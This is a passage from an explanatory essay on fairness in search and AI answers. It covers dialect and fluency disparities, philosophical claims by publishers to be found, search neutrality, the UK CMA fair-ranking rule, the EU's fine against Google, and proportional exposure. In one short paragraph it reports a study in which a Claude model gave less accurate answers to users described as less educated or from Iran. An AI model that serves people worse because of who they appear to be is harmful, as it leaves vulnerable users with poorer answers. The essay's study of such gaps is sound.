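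In one test, the researchers rewrote questions to change only the dialect, and all six models did worse on the African American Language versions. In another, they used questions from different groups of patients. All six did worse again, five of them by a statistically significant margin, and the gap tended to be about 1.7 times as large. All twelve comparisons went in the same direction, but neither test measures the size of the effect precisely. The rewriting added some noise, which probably exaggerated the effect in the first test, and the patients' questions in the second differed in content as well as dialect.

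This finding is more serious than a gap in average satisfaction, because some people got worse results than others with the same need due to how they phrased their queries. A ranking that ignores ethnicity meets a narrow standard of non-discrimination, but it can still place a document further from one person's query than from another's.

Similar differences appear when a language model writes the reply. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models' performance and the sophistication of their reasoning varied between African American English and Standard American English, and that general improvements in the models had not removed the disparity. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked at people whose first language isn't English. They made 190,911 variants of real users' prompts, differing in fluency, and gave them to 34 models. The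 models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weaker vocabulary and rhetoric, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. These were writing tasks, where users sometimes want their style imitated, so the mirroring is easier to excuse than it would be in an answer about eviction law.

The language of a search also affects which sources people get. Zha (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, tested the AI summaries on Google and Baidu with 1,920 health queries covering 12 countries and four languages. Asking in a country's official language instead of English multiplied the share of local sources by 3.5 to 13.5. Local sources aren't always better, and they may not matter for a question about measles, but they matter a lot for a question about eviction, because the law depends on where the tenant lives. An immigrant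 who searches in English in a country with another official language could easily get advice from the wrong legal system.

Searching in the local language doesn't solve everything, however. In *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a study of news in nine countries, all four language models relied on a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did, even for local users searching in their own language. The models also generally drew on less diverse outlets, particularly for foreign users and tourists.

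A system may also treat people differently because of what they say about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) attached short biographies to two sets of test questions and changed only the person's level of education. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. The Claude model of the time was significantly less accurate for less educated users on both sets, and did worst for less educated users from Iran. Llama 3 did worse on one set when given any biography, whatever the person's education. These models are now old, and their results differ so much that they support few conclusions about current models, but the differences do show that an audit of one company's model can't replace an audit of another's.

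The evidence for languages other than English is thinner than the number of studies suggests. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, used only three questions for each of these languages, and everyone who ran the queries was in the United States, which may have changed the links they got. Dialect and reading level also need testing together, since a system might handle differences in either one but fail when they are combined. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes such a test, using the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as its example. Auditors would compare how often answers are correct and how many turns a conversation takes for each combination of dialect and reading level.

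### Why equal scores can hide unequal needs

The system could be failing one group in any of several ways even if an audit finds no gap between groups.

Average satisfaction mostly reflects the people who search most. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine where people in their twenties make up 80% of the traffic and people over fifty 10%. If the engine handles questions about retirement badly, the overall average will barely move. Looking at retirement questions alone might not reveal the problem, because younger people just starting a pension could be happy with results that are useless to someone about to retire.

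Another problem is that correcting for the difficulty of queries can hide unequal service. Take a system that answers 90% of common queries and 50% of rare ones, whoever asks. If 39% of younger people's queries are rare and 30% of older people's are, the younger group gets a good answer 74% of the time and the older group 78%. An audit that compares the groups on the same queries would find no gap, because the system never treats two people differently for the same query. But the younger group is still worse served overall, because a larger share of its queries are rare.

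The right figure to use depends on why equal access matters. If the aim is only to avoid discrimination, it is the matched comparison. The argument from primary goods supports the unmatched figure instead. That argument starts from what people need to pursue their own aims, and people with different aims ask different questions, so an auditor who removes those differences leaves out part of what the argument covers.

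The measures can also mislead. Suppose the tenants see guides A, B and C, and all of them click on A and read for more than 30 seconds. The 60% whom A serves find their answer. The tenants in public housing don't know that different rules apply to them, so they have no reason to search again. The tenants who struggle with legal language spend the longest on the page because they can't follow it. Every group gets a perfect score for successful clicks, although 40% of the tenants have learned nothing they can use.

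These cases look the same in click data. A better test would be to ask people what they needed and check later whether they had found it, but asking is expensive, so search companies use clicks.

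## Whether publishers have a claim to be found

Showing A, D and E gives every tenant an answer but leaves the publishers of B and C without readers. If only searchers are owed access, those publishers have no complaint. Some philosophers and lawyers think publishers can have a complaint of their own, because whoever ranks the results hands out something publishers need.

### Attention as a scarce good

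The philosopher Seth Lazar develops this idea in his theory of communicative justice. Communication, as Lazar defines it, requires one person to express something and another to attend to it. Expression online costs almost nothing, so attention is the scarce part. Platforms distribute it by filtering, which cuts everything available down to a shortlist, and by ranking what remains. Lazar writes mainly about social media, but he counts answering search queries as another way of distributing attention. His argument runs roughly as follows:

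1. Attention is scarce, and people benefit from receiving it.
2. Platforms can't avoid deciding who gets it.
3. When a central authority distributes a scarce good among moral equals, each of them has a right to a just share.
4. So people have a claim of justice on how platforms distribute attention.

The second premise rules out the reply that platforms should not intervene, because even a list with the newest posts first favours some people over others. Lazar supports the first premise by saying that listening to someone acknowledges them as a member of the moral community. Everyone is due this acknowledgement. Esteem, which takes sustained and demanding attention, goes beyond this minimum.

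Lazar concludes that people have a right to be heard by some suitable audience, though not necessarily a large one. They can forfeit this right by what they say, and other considerations can outweigh it.

Attention benefits both the speakers who receive it and the audiences who learn something or enjoy themselves, and Lazar treats the distribution of benefits to each group as a separate problem. For speakers, he borrows the principle of fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls applied to jobs. Speakers may gain an audience through greater talent or effort, but morally irrelevant factors shouldn't shut anyone out, especially if they result from injustice elsewhere in society.

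The first aim for audiences is to serve everyone's interests in communication as well as possible. Lazar adds what he calls structural prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people whom society already marginalises, so that their position doesn't also leave them worse informed. This is narrower than Parfit's priority for the worse off. It gives extra weight to a tenant who needs guide E because her schools were bad, but not to a well-educated tenant who is too tired for legal language. The same principles cover burdens, such as the work of blocking abusers, which falls on the victims if a platform leaves it to users.

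Rawls put fair opportunity ahead of his principle for income and wealth. Lazar gives neither speakers nor audiences priority, and he would consider less equal opportunity for speakers if audiences would be much better served. Showing A, D and E would therefore probably be acceptable under his theory, because it gives 40% of the tenants an answer, though it leaves two publishers worse off.

### A chance to speak or a right to be heard

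*Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* sets out the rights and opportunities that citizens need for equal and substantive communicative freedom. Cohen and Fung defend a fair opportunity for expression, but say this doesn't include a right to have others listen. Lazar thinks they should go further. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Lazar accepts that a platform can only put something in front of people and can't make them pay attention. It matters most for someone whose page is online but ranks 400th for every query, because almost nobody will see the page and be able to decide whether she is worth listening to.

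In *A Right to Reach an Audience*, the legal scholar Jennifer Chandler takes a position between these two and applies it to search engines. She builds on a 1967 article by Jerome Barron, who argued that free speech was largely a myth for people with unpopular ideas because they had no access to the mass media. Chandler writes that the internet gave many more people the means to speak but moved the bottleneck to the "selection intermediaries" that choose what listeners see. She argues that speakers have no right to a listener's attention, because communication has to be voluntary on both sides, but that they do have a right not to be screened out by intermediaries using criteria the listener wouldn't have chosen.

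Under Chandler's test, the legal aid group has no complaint if guide D ranks low because tenants prefer other guides. But if D ranks low because the group doesn't buy advertising, both the group and the tenants who needed the guide have a complaint.

Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, argues from political equality instead. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, he holds that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, through formal means such as votes and informal ones such as persuasion. To show that reach on social media is far from equal, Brown cites a study of Twitter by Zhu and Lerman in which the top 1% of users got far more attention than the other 99% combined.

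His remedy is a "recommendation floor". He imagines a platform where the median user's political posts get fewer than 500 views a week in total. The platform would guarantee each verified person 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week, or up to 5,000 in all. It would show the posts to people with matching interests, so a post about bike lanes in Tokyo might go to people there who follow urban planning.

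Brown limits the floor to politics partly because of an argument by the legal scholar Erin Miller. Miller argues that a small audience is enough for most purposes, such as self-respect, and that each additional listener adds less. But political influence is positional, so a thousand readers don't help much if the other side has a million. Brown's argument would therefore cover a campaign group's page on rent control, but probably not a guide to eviction procedure. Miller's point about small audiences applies to both pages. If the first few readers matter most to a publisher, that is a reason to guarantee every publisher a minimum audience, but not to give them all equal audiences.

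### Being ignored as a knower

In *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy*, Smith and Archer (2020) base the claim to be found on what people know. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone as a knower, for example when prejudice makes listeners believe her less than they should. Smith and Archer argue that failing to give people the attention they are due as knowers is a separate injustice, since being credible doesn't help someone whom nobody hears.

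People who suffer such a deficit have less influence over what others believe, which issues count as important, and what everyone takes for granted in a discussion. The deficit can be absolute or relative. A long report on poverty might quote enough poor people to meet some minimum standard and still give far more space to the rich. Smith and Archer cite a study of British news in which people experiencing poverty featured in only 13% of reports about poverty. Such deficits tend to reinforce themselves, because people don't seek out those they are used to not hearing from.

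Suppose someone searches for what it is like to be evicted, and the results come only from law firms and landlords' associations. People who have been evicted know things that these publishers don't. If Smith and Archer are right, excluding those people from the results wrongs them and also leaves the searcher less well informed.

However, a designer can't use Smith and Archer's argument to decide how much exposure to give anyone. A deficit is unjust by definition, since it means less attention than a person is due, but they say they don't offer a full theory of how much that is. They also leave new digital media to future work. The argument is more useful for noticing who is missing from the results.

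Noticing an imbalance may not be enough to change it. In 2013, the journalist Adrienne LaFrance checked a year of her own reporting and found that only 25% of the people she had quoted or mentioned were women. A similar check two years later gave the same result. A search operator can correct an imbalance more easily, because it can measure exposure in its logs and change it with a formula.

### Whose attention is it?

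In his third premise, Lazar treats a platform as an authority that distributes attention, but the attention belongs to the searchers. A tenant who asks a librarian for a guide to eviction doesn't expect the librarian to consider which author is due a recommendation.

In *Speech Engines*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues that a search engine is better understood as an advisor that helps users reach their own goals than as a neutral conduit for websites or an editor with its own opinions. He rejects these two common theories because both overlook users. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a blog post about the article, he concludes that the law may prevent dishonesty, but that disagreement about the right results is no basis for regulation. An advisor should be loyal to the person it advises, so on this view a publisher with a bad ranking has a complaint only if the ranking also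 fails searchers.

Brown considers a similar objection about social media. He replies that users could scroll past posts they don't want, and that recommendation systems often misjudge what people want. These replies are weaker for search. The tenants read only three results, so one unwanted result takes up a third of what they read, and a typed question is better evidence of what someone wants than how long they watched a video.

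A better reply is that publishers' claims often don't conflict with searchers' needs. Guides A, B and C all serve the same tenants. If they take turns in first place, with D and E always below them, every tenant gets an answer on every search and every publisher of a usable guide gets readers. The publisher of B can reasonably ask for this rotation, but not for B to replace D, because a quarter of the tenants would lose their answer.

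Simulations in *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that platforms can be fairer to the people who make content while keeping users satisfied. Changing the order in which a platform recommended new items, using ordered pairwise comparisons, greatly increased the chance of fair outcomes for all creators. The change worked best early in a platform's life and helped less the more biased the platform's history was. An established search engine might therefore benefit less.

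### Spam, duplicates and small publishers

A right to be found could also reward whoever publishes the most. Suppose each of the five usable eviction guides gets 20% of the exposure. If A's publisher posts three reworded copies, each of the eight guides gets 12.5%, and that publisher's share rises from 20% to 50%.

Publishers put a lot of effort into their rankings. *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization* (2022) cites a 2018 estimate that search engine optimization, the business of making pages rank higher, was worth $80 billion in the United States. Rankings can also influence what people write. *Driving the Herd* (2021) examines how a search engine could steer publishers who want a high rank towards one part of a topic. Information about the rest would then become scarcer, and anyone searching for it later would get worse results. So a badly designed right to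 be found could worsen both the rankings and the collection of documents being ranked.

Attaching the right to people instead of pages would solve much of this problem. Brown's floor belongs to a verified person, and posting more than ten times a week brings no additional guaranteed views. Tying the right to a person is harder on the web, where one person can run many sites under different names. Requiring publishers to prove who they are would also deter some who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tenant writing about her current landlord.

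The idea that the claim belongs to people rather than pages explains why a duplicate page seems to deserve nothing. Leaving out guide C silences nobody if it is a copy that A's publisher put on another site. But if a tenants' group wrote C independently, leaving it out means the group goes unheard, even though searchers lose nothing in either case.

Organisations are a harder case. Smith and Archer think only those who can be knowers are due this kind of attention, though they allow that a corporation could count if groups can be agents in their own right. A legal aid group seems to have a good claim even if groups cannot be agents, because its members are trying to tell people something. A shop that wants customers has an interest in fair competition, which matters but has little to do with being heard.

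For both, the claim seems stronger when the publisher is small. Readers visit large news sites directly, but Miller, quoted by Brown, points out that blogs and web pages get no visitors unless an algorithm picks them up. Small publishers may also have less bargaining power. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that small and medium-sized firms struggle to protect or earn money from content that search systems use to generate answers, and that this concentrates revenue among the dominant companies.

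### Ranking as speech

A search company might reply that its ranking is its own speech, so nobody has a right to a place in it. American courts have been receptive to this argument. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), self-described promoters of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for removing their websites from its results. The court compared the ranking to a newspaper editor's choice of stories and dismissed the case. In *E-ventures v. Google* (2017), a search optimization firm sued after Google removed 231 of its clients' websites, and Google won on similar grounds.

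Whitney and Simpson (2019), in *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, find the comparison between search engines and newspapers weak. A shop also chooses and arranges products to tell customers something, but few people would call the layout of a Target store protected speech. Newspapers generally stand behind what they print, whereas Google has sometimes disowned its results. When an antisemitic site came first for the query "Jew", Google posted a note saying that its results came from algorithms and didn't reflect its employees' beliefs. Whitney and Simpson conclude that only some search results deserve special protection.

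The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media platforms make expressive choices when they use their own standards to decide what to display and in what order. It did not settle whether a recommendation algorithm is speech. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brown suspects it can be. He imagines a newspaper editor who prints whatever readers find engaging, regardless of subject. That policy expresses a view about what readers deserve, and programming it into an algorithm wouldn't obviously change this. Choosing a formula for relevance could be expressive in the same way.

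But even if Brown is right, a company's freedom from government interference doesn't settle how it should use that freedom. A newspaper may have the right to print a one-sided front page, but readers can still call it unfair. The objection therefore works better as a limit on what a government can enforce than as a rebuttal of a moral claim. The law also varies by jurisdiction. According to *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), American law treats search results mainly as expression, while the European Union approaches them largely through data protection and gives very large search engines specific duties.

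### From feeds to queries

Most of these arguments concern social media feeds, where people scroll without asking for anything in particular. Giving a little-known speaker a place in a feed often just replaces one guess about what people want with another. In search, people have stated a need, so a result that doesn't meet it clearly leaves the searcher worse off. This makes a guaranteed minimum of attention, like Brown's floor, much harder to justify in search.

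On the other hand, the query helps to identify the "suitable audience" in Lazar's theory, which is the people whose need the document meets. For guide D, that audience is the tenants in public housing, and the group that wrote D has a strong claim to reach them because nothing else on the list serves them. Document F is off topic, so its publisher has no claim on this query, even if it has few readers elsewhere.

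Search is also the fallback when other channels fail. Brown argues that shadowbanning, in which a platform stops recommending a post without deleting it, needs justification just as removal does. But people who look for a shadowbanned post can still find it through search. A small publisher whose page is missing from a search engine's index may have no such alternative. The claim to be findable by some reasonable query therefore seems much stronger than the claim to a place on any particular page of results. Meeting it also burdens searchers very little, since a page can be in the index without displacing anything they want to read.

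Among documents that are all findable and relevant, Chandler's test and Lazar's principle can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the publisher of B objects that its guide always ranks below A. The objection is weak under Chandler's test, because the tenants would have chosen ranking by relevance. It is stronger under Lazar's principle, because estimates of relevance are unlikely to be precise enough to separate the two guides, and the tenants would lose almost nothing if the guides alternated in rank.

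## Judging every source by the same criteria

The publisher of B might accept ranking second in every search if it were sure that the system had judged both guides in the same way. On this procedural view of fairness, a ranking is fair if the operator applied acceptable criteria to everyone, however unequal the resulting exposure. People accept exam results on much the same basis. The view suits operators and regulators because neither has to decide how much attention anyone deserves.

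### Strong and weak neutrality

The usual name for this idea is search neutrality. In its strong form, nothing except relevance may affect a document's score. In its weak form, the operator may use any criteria apart from improper ones, such as whether the publisher buys advertising from it. The two conditions can be written like this:

strong: if relevance of a = relevance of b, then score of a = score of b

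weak: score of a if its publisher advertises = score of a if its publisher doesn't advertise

The strong condition compares two documents, so anyone checking it has to know how relevant each one really is. The weak condition compares a document with itself, so an auditor with access to the system could check it by changing that one fact, running the query again and seeing whether the score changes.

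The strong form also rules out some criteria that few people object to. For example, a system that ranks pages lower for carrying malware breaks the rule, unless relevance includes safety.

Neither form requires everyone to see the same results. *Search Engines and Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the query "eagles", which may bring up a bird conservation society, a football team or a rock band, depending on what the search engine has inferred about the person. The system can still score all three sites by one formula, with the searcher's interests as an input.

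### Links, money and the already prominent

Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum made the best-known early case against search engines in *Shaping the Web* (2000). They argued that search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of site at the expense of others, and that ranking by links and payment favoured sites that were already prominent.

Payment is the simpler mechanism. GoTo, a search engine of the late 1990s, auctioned its top places to the highest bidders. An engine that keeps adverts apart from its other results still depends on advertisers for income. *Search Engines and Ethics* quotes a 1998 warning from Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, that search engines funded this way would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

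Links work more slowly. PageRank, Google's original method, treats a link to a page rather like a citation of an academic paper, and a link from an important page counts for more:

score of a page = base amount + 0.85 × sum over linking pages of (linking page's score ÷ number of links on it)

If a famous site has a score of 10 and links to 20 pages, it adds 0.425 to the score of each. An obscure site with a score of 1 that also links to 20 pages adds 0.0425 to each, so one link from the famous site is worth ten from obscure ones. A new page that nobody links to gets only the base amount. It then ranks low, so few people find it and link to it. *Search Engines and Ethics* reports that Alejandro Diaz found in 2008 that the highest scores tended to go to large companies such as Amazon and eBay, while millions of ordinary pages had some of the lowest.

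PageRank uses the same formula for every page, so it passes the weak test. It passes the strong test only if links measure relevance, which they do imperfectly. Much of Introna and Nissenbaum's complaint is therefore about unequal outcomes, and even-handed criteria wouldn't fully address it.

They cared about outcomes because they saw the Web as a public good. Elgesem (2008), in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, quotes their argument that search engines reduce the Web's value as a public forum if they systematically narrow what people can find. They wanted companies to publish the details of their ranking algorithms, partly so that honest web designers could show the engines what their pages were relevant to.

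### Elgesem's duty to keep to a published policy

Elgesem agrees that search engines are public services but concludes that their duty is more limited. He rejects the argument that a private company offering a free service owes its users nothing because they can go elsewhere. People trust search engines, and he thinks this trust creates obligations.

He compares a list of search results to a witness's testimony. A judge considers how credible the witness is and how likely the statement is on other grounds. A searcher can similarly weigh the results against what she already knows and the wording of her query. If the results look poor, she can reword the query and learn from what comes back.

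Hidden bias makes it hard for people to learn from failed searches. Suppose a tenant looking for free advice gets three pages from law firms. The index may contain no free guide, or she may have used the wrong words. If the engine might also be favouring firms that advertise, she can't tell which of these is the cause, so she can't learn from the failure how to search better.

Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat the capacity to reason, in themselves and others, as an end and never merely as a means. A liar violates this principle by making the victim reason from false information. Elgesem thinks undisclosed bias in a search engine wrongs the searcher in a similar way, so he argues that companies must publish their ranking policies and follow them. He calls a search engine "objective" if it tries to keep to its own stated policies, and he doesn't claim that a completely unbiased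 one is possible.

This duty is weaker than either form of neutrality. Elgesem sees nothing wrong with GoTo's auction as long as searchers knew about it, whereas Google would deceive its users if it mixed paid results with those it presents as unpaid. By the same reasoning, a company could favour its own services as long as it said so. That seems too permissive for an engine that nearly everyone uses, because disclosure may keep searchers from being misled but doesn't help publishers who have no other way to reach them.

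Elgesem doesn't think search companies have to publish their algorithms, because spammers would use the details to raise their own pages in the results. He cites an estimate from 2004 that spam already made up 10–15% of web pages. More spam would make results worse for searchers, and small sites might lose most, since being found would depend even more on having money for search engine optimization. He also considers letting a panel of experts inspect the algorithms in private, which he thinks could catch secret paid results but wouldn't help people search better.

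A published ranking policy helps least when people know little about their subject. Elgesem contrasts looking up a song's lyrics, where you recognise the right answer, with learning about a disease. The eviction query is more like the second case, since a tenant won't learn from the policy that public housing has its own rules.

### Neutral compared with what?

James Grimmelmann, the legal scholar who sees search engines as advisors to their users, doubts that neutrality makes sense as a standard for search. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), he argues that search engines exist to treat websites differently. Every ranking favours something, and one publisher can rise only if another falls. A critic needs an unbiased ranking for comparison to show that another is biased. Relevance doesn't provide one, because it depends on what the searcher wants, and people who type the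 same words want different things.

In the eviction search, rewarding legal detail would favour A, while rewarding readable prose would favour E. Giving both qualities equal weight is also a choice the operator makes.

Others have gone further. The encyclopedia entry *Search Engines and Ethics* describes the legal scholar Eric Goldman's view that bias is "necessary and desirable", the unavoidable result of editorial control. Tobias Blanke argues that nobody should expect neutral results from search engines because their makers didn't design them to be neutral. The entry objects that this begs the question, unless Blanke means that a neutral design is impossible. Grimmelmann's argument is better because it gives a reason to think a neutral design is impossible.

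His critique is a serious problem for strong neutrality, which needs a correct measure of relevance. It is less of a problem for the weak form, because we can find out whether advertising affects a publisher's rank without knowing what the right rank would have been.

The weak rule forbids using certain factors to rank sites, but those factors can still affect rankings indirectly. Advertising makes a site better known, and better-known sites attract links, so a system that ranks by links can reward advertising without using it as a criterion. Someone also has to list the forbidden reasons, which two regulators tried to do in 2026.

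### The British rule on fair ranking

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules of conduct on companies it has found to hold "strategic market status". It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. Google accounts for more than 90% of general search, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services*.

On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a rule on how Google ranks search results, which takes effect on 17 December. Its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), explains the rule and divides it into three parts. Google must rank its unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, it must explain how it ranks and give notice of important changes, and it must give publishers a way to raise concerns.

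The legal text is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. When Google ranks a publisher's content, it may not consider whether the publisher:

- buys advertising from Google
- has some other commercial deal or contract with Google
- has refused to let Google use its content in AI search features, or in services outside search
- has exercised legal or contractual rights against Google.

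Google must also judge its own products by the same objective criteria as other companies' equivalent products. The ban on punishing a refusal supports separate British rules on how Google's AI uses publishers' content.

This is almost exactly weak neutrality. Nothing in the list depends on knowing the ideal order of results. The word "objective" might have set a stronger requirement, but the CMA declined to define it. A few companies, including Skyscanner and Trainline, had asked for a clearer definition, with criteria based on standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied that the plain meaning was clear enough. Its examples of objective criteria are relevance and quality, terms that Grimmelmann says leave room for dispute.

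The lack of a definition of "objective" matters most in disputes that don't involve Google's own interests. One respondent wanted an explicit duty to apply the same criteria to different outside businesses, and the CMA thought its text already covered this. That isn't obvious from the wording, since the clause about "the same, objective criteria" mentions only Google's products and those of third parties. If a ranking signal favoured large law firms over legal aid groups, a legal aid group would have to argue, without a definition to cite, that the signal wasn't objective.

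Besides the ordinary list of links, the rule covers how Google ranks and presents unpaid results in AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search). It also covers where the ordinary results appear relative to these features. It does not cover paid results.

Google may rank a new feature for up to six months without applying the same criteria to rival products, because it can't know how useful the feature is until people have used it. The bans on considering advertising, contracts, refusals and legal claims still apply. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to be able to extend it just by notifying the regulator. The CMA limited it to new features and to the shortest period strictly necessary, and must approve any extension or any test of a major improvement. Even so, six months at the top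 of the page could be long enough for a feature to win users from a rival, particularly a small one.

The duty to explain resembles Elgesem's proposal. Google has to give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy. It has to give 15 business days' notice of a significant change that it can explain but that publishers can't do much about, such as when it added the language model BERT to search in 2019. It doesn't have to release information that would let people manipulate the results.

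In the third part, the CMA largely avoids judging outcomes. Publishers can report that a change has distorted a market, and if at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days, Google must send details to the CMA. But a complaint doesn't qualify if it is only about one publisher's rank compared with another's. A publisher that Google has manually removed from the index has more recourse, including dispute resolution outside Google's own process. The rule therefore protects publishers' ability to be found more than their rank, which is fitting because they have a stronger claim to being findable than to ranking first.

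Checking compliance will be difficult. The CMA had proposed an independent audit at the outset but has dropped it for now. Google will instead submit a plan, then reports every six months in the first year and annually after that if the CMA is satisfied. The regulator can demand internal information or commission outside experts, so it could run the test that weak neutrality makes possible. Publishers can't run that test because they have no way to rerun a query with one fact changed.

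### Google's own services in the European Union

The European Union has concentrated on one kind of improper ranking, where search companies favour results they own. Its Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

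On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million. The €890 million total in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) includes a second fine over Google's app store. Google had placed its own services at the top of the page or given them better visuals and filters, without giving rival services the same prominence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) lists these Google services, which include shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

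The Commission's test has three parts, which Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out:

1. Google offers a service distinct from search and shows it among or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

The first part is the hardest to apply, because every results page is in some sense Google's own product. A box of results counts as a separate service if people can use it to filter and compare offers in order to buy, or to do something unrelated to searching, such as playing a game. It also counts as separate if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool instead of searching all websites. The sports box falls under the decision because it relies mostly on licensed data, and the solitaire game does because Google's programmers wrote it. By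 this reasoning, a Google tool that filled in court forms for tenants would probably be a separate service, but an ordinary link to guide A would not.

The decision goes further than the British rule because the European Commission examined particular boxes and found them unlawful, but it is narrower in that it makes no finding about AI Overviews. The Commission is still discussing with Google how to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

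Google had 60 days to comply. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September the company changed its European results so that rivals such as Booking.com and Expedia can appear before its own services. Google warned that this would make the results worse. It could be right, since a built-in box with live prices is convenient, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

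The new layout also raises the question of who should benefit when Google can no longer favour its own services. ShortTermRentalz, a trade site, reports that searches for flights, hotels and restaurants will show one box for comparison and booking platforms and another for direct suppliers. The suppliers' box won't have date filters or live prices. The railway association CER (2026) and airline and hospitality groups had already raised the concern that compliance might favour online intermediaries over companies that sell directly. A hotel that used to compete with Google's box may now compete with Booking.com's place on the page. This is Grimmelmann's problem in practice. Banning self-preference removes one kind of favouritism, but someone still has to decide how hotels and booking sites should rank against each other, which the ban doesn't specify.

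A second European case concerns Google's site reputation abuse policy, which penalises sites that publish other companies' material to take advantage of their own good ranking. The Commission opened a formal investigation in November 2025 over concern that the policy unfairly disadvantages news organisations and other publishers, as reported in PYMNTS's *European Commission Probes Google Over Potential Search Ranking Abuses* (2025). The policy applies to every site, but it can still mainly affect news sites because many of them earn money from such material. The weak test can't settle whether that is unfair, because the policy doesn't depend on who the publisher is.

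### What happens to the tenants

If distance is the best available estimate of relevance, sorting the eviction guides by distance satisfies both forms of neutrality. The system measures every guide the same way, and nobody has paid for a place. But it still shows A, B and C every time, and 40% of the tenants never get a usable answer.

Banning improper criteria does affect publishers. Suppose the system adds 0.09 to the score of any guide whose publisher advertises, and only C's publisher does. C rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and passes B, which then gets about a fifth less attention. B's publisher would have good reason to object, although the tenants' chances of finding an answer wouldn't change.

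Now suppose that the legal aid group behind D is the only advertiser. The bonus raises D's score from 0.72 to 0.81, which puts it ahead of C, and the page now serves 85% of the tenants. Banning the bonus brings that share back down to 60%. When a ranking improves for a bad reason, a rule against that reason makes the ranking worse. The ban is still right, since tenants in public housing shouldn't depend on a charity's advertising budget.

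Procedure matters more to a tenant who knows to add "public housing" to her query, which should bring up D. If the operator had pushed D down because the legal aid group once sued it, she would not find her answer. The British rule forbids demoting a source for that reason.

Strong neutrality would prevent the operator from helping the other tenants, because showing A, D and E means putting guides with relevance 0.72 and 0.70 above one with 0.88. Weak neutrality permits this as long as the operator applies the same rule to every publisher, such as skipping any guide that serves only people the page already serves. The CMA seems to leave room for such a rule in its decision, since it accepts that Google may need to measure the usefulness of a whole page when it tests a new feature. Google might have to announce such a change 15 business days ahead, but nothing requires it to make one.

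The operator could also vary which of the two guides, A or B, comes first, for instance by tossing a coin. This treats them alike but ranks them by something other than relevance or quality. The CMA declined to define "objective", which left open whether a coin toss counts as an objective criterion.

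## Exposure in proportion to relevance

Tossing a coin to decide whether A or B comes first gives the two guides equal exposure, although the system rates A slightly higher. Much of the research on fair ranking looks for something between a coin toss and strict sorting, based on the idea that a document deserves exposure in proportion to its relevance. A is about 2% more relevant than B, so it should get about 2% more exposure, but sorting gives it 58% more.

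Suppose for now that tenants read five results, so that every guide that is near enough gets some attention.

| Guide | Relevance | Share of exposure when sorted | Share in proportion to relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 33.9% | 22.5% |
| B | 0.88 | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| C | 0.80 | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| D | 0.72 | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| E | 0.70 | 13.1% | 17.5% |

Sorting gives A 2.6 times as much exposure as E, though A is only 1.3 times as relevant. Making exposure proportional to relevance cuts A's exposure by a third, raises E's by a third, and barely changes B's.

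### Equity of attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, turned the idea into a definition. A ranking offers equity of attention if, for every pair of documents,

attention to a ÷ relevance of a = attention to b ÷ relevance of b

A single ranking will almost never give documents exposure in proportion to their relevance. Searchers' reading habits determine how much attention each rank gets, while relevance depends on the query and the documents, so the two would match only by luck. They can never match when two documents are equally relevant, because one must be ranked above the other.

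Biega and colleagues therefore apply the rule to a series of rankings. Each document's total attention over the series should be proportional to its total relevance, and a document that got too little attention in one search can get more in the next. They measure the unfairness of a series by adding up the gaps between the attention each document received and the attention it deserved.

The eviction guides illustrate such an account. After one search in the usual order, A has received 11.4 percentage points more exposure than it deserved. E is 4.4 points behind, D 3.4, C 3.0 and B 0.6. For the next search, a simple method adds each guide's shortfall to the share it deserves in that search and ranks the guides by the total. The second tenant therefore sees them in the order C, B, E, D, A. The total gap rises from 0.23 to 0.26, whereas repeating the first order would have doubled it to 0.46.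 C is now the one ahead, and later searches correct that.

The second tenant gets a slightly worse page than the first. To limit this loss, Biega and colleagues require each reordered page to keep at least a chosen fraction of the original's usefulness. An optimisation program then looks for the order that reduces unfairness most within that limit.

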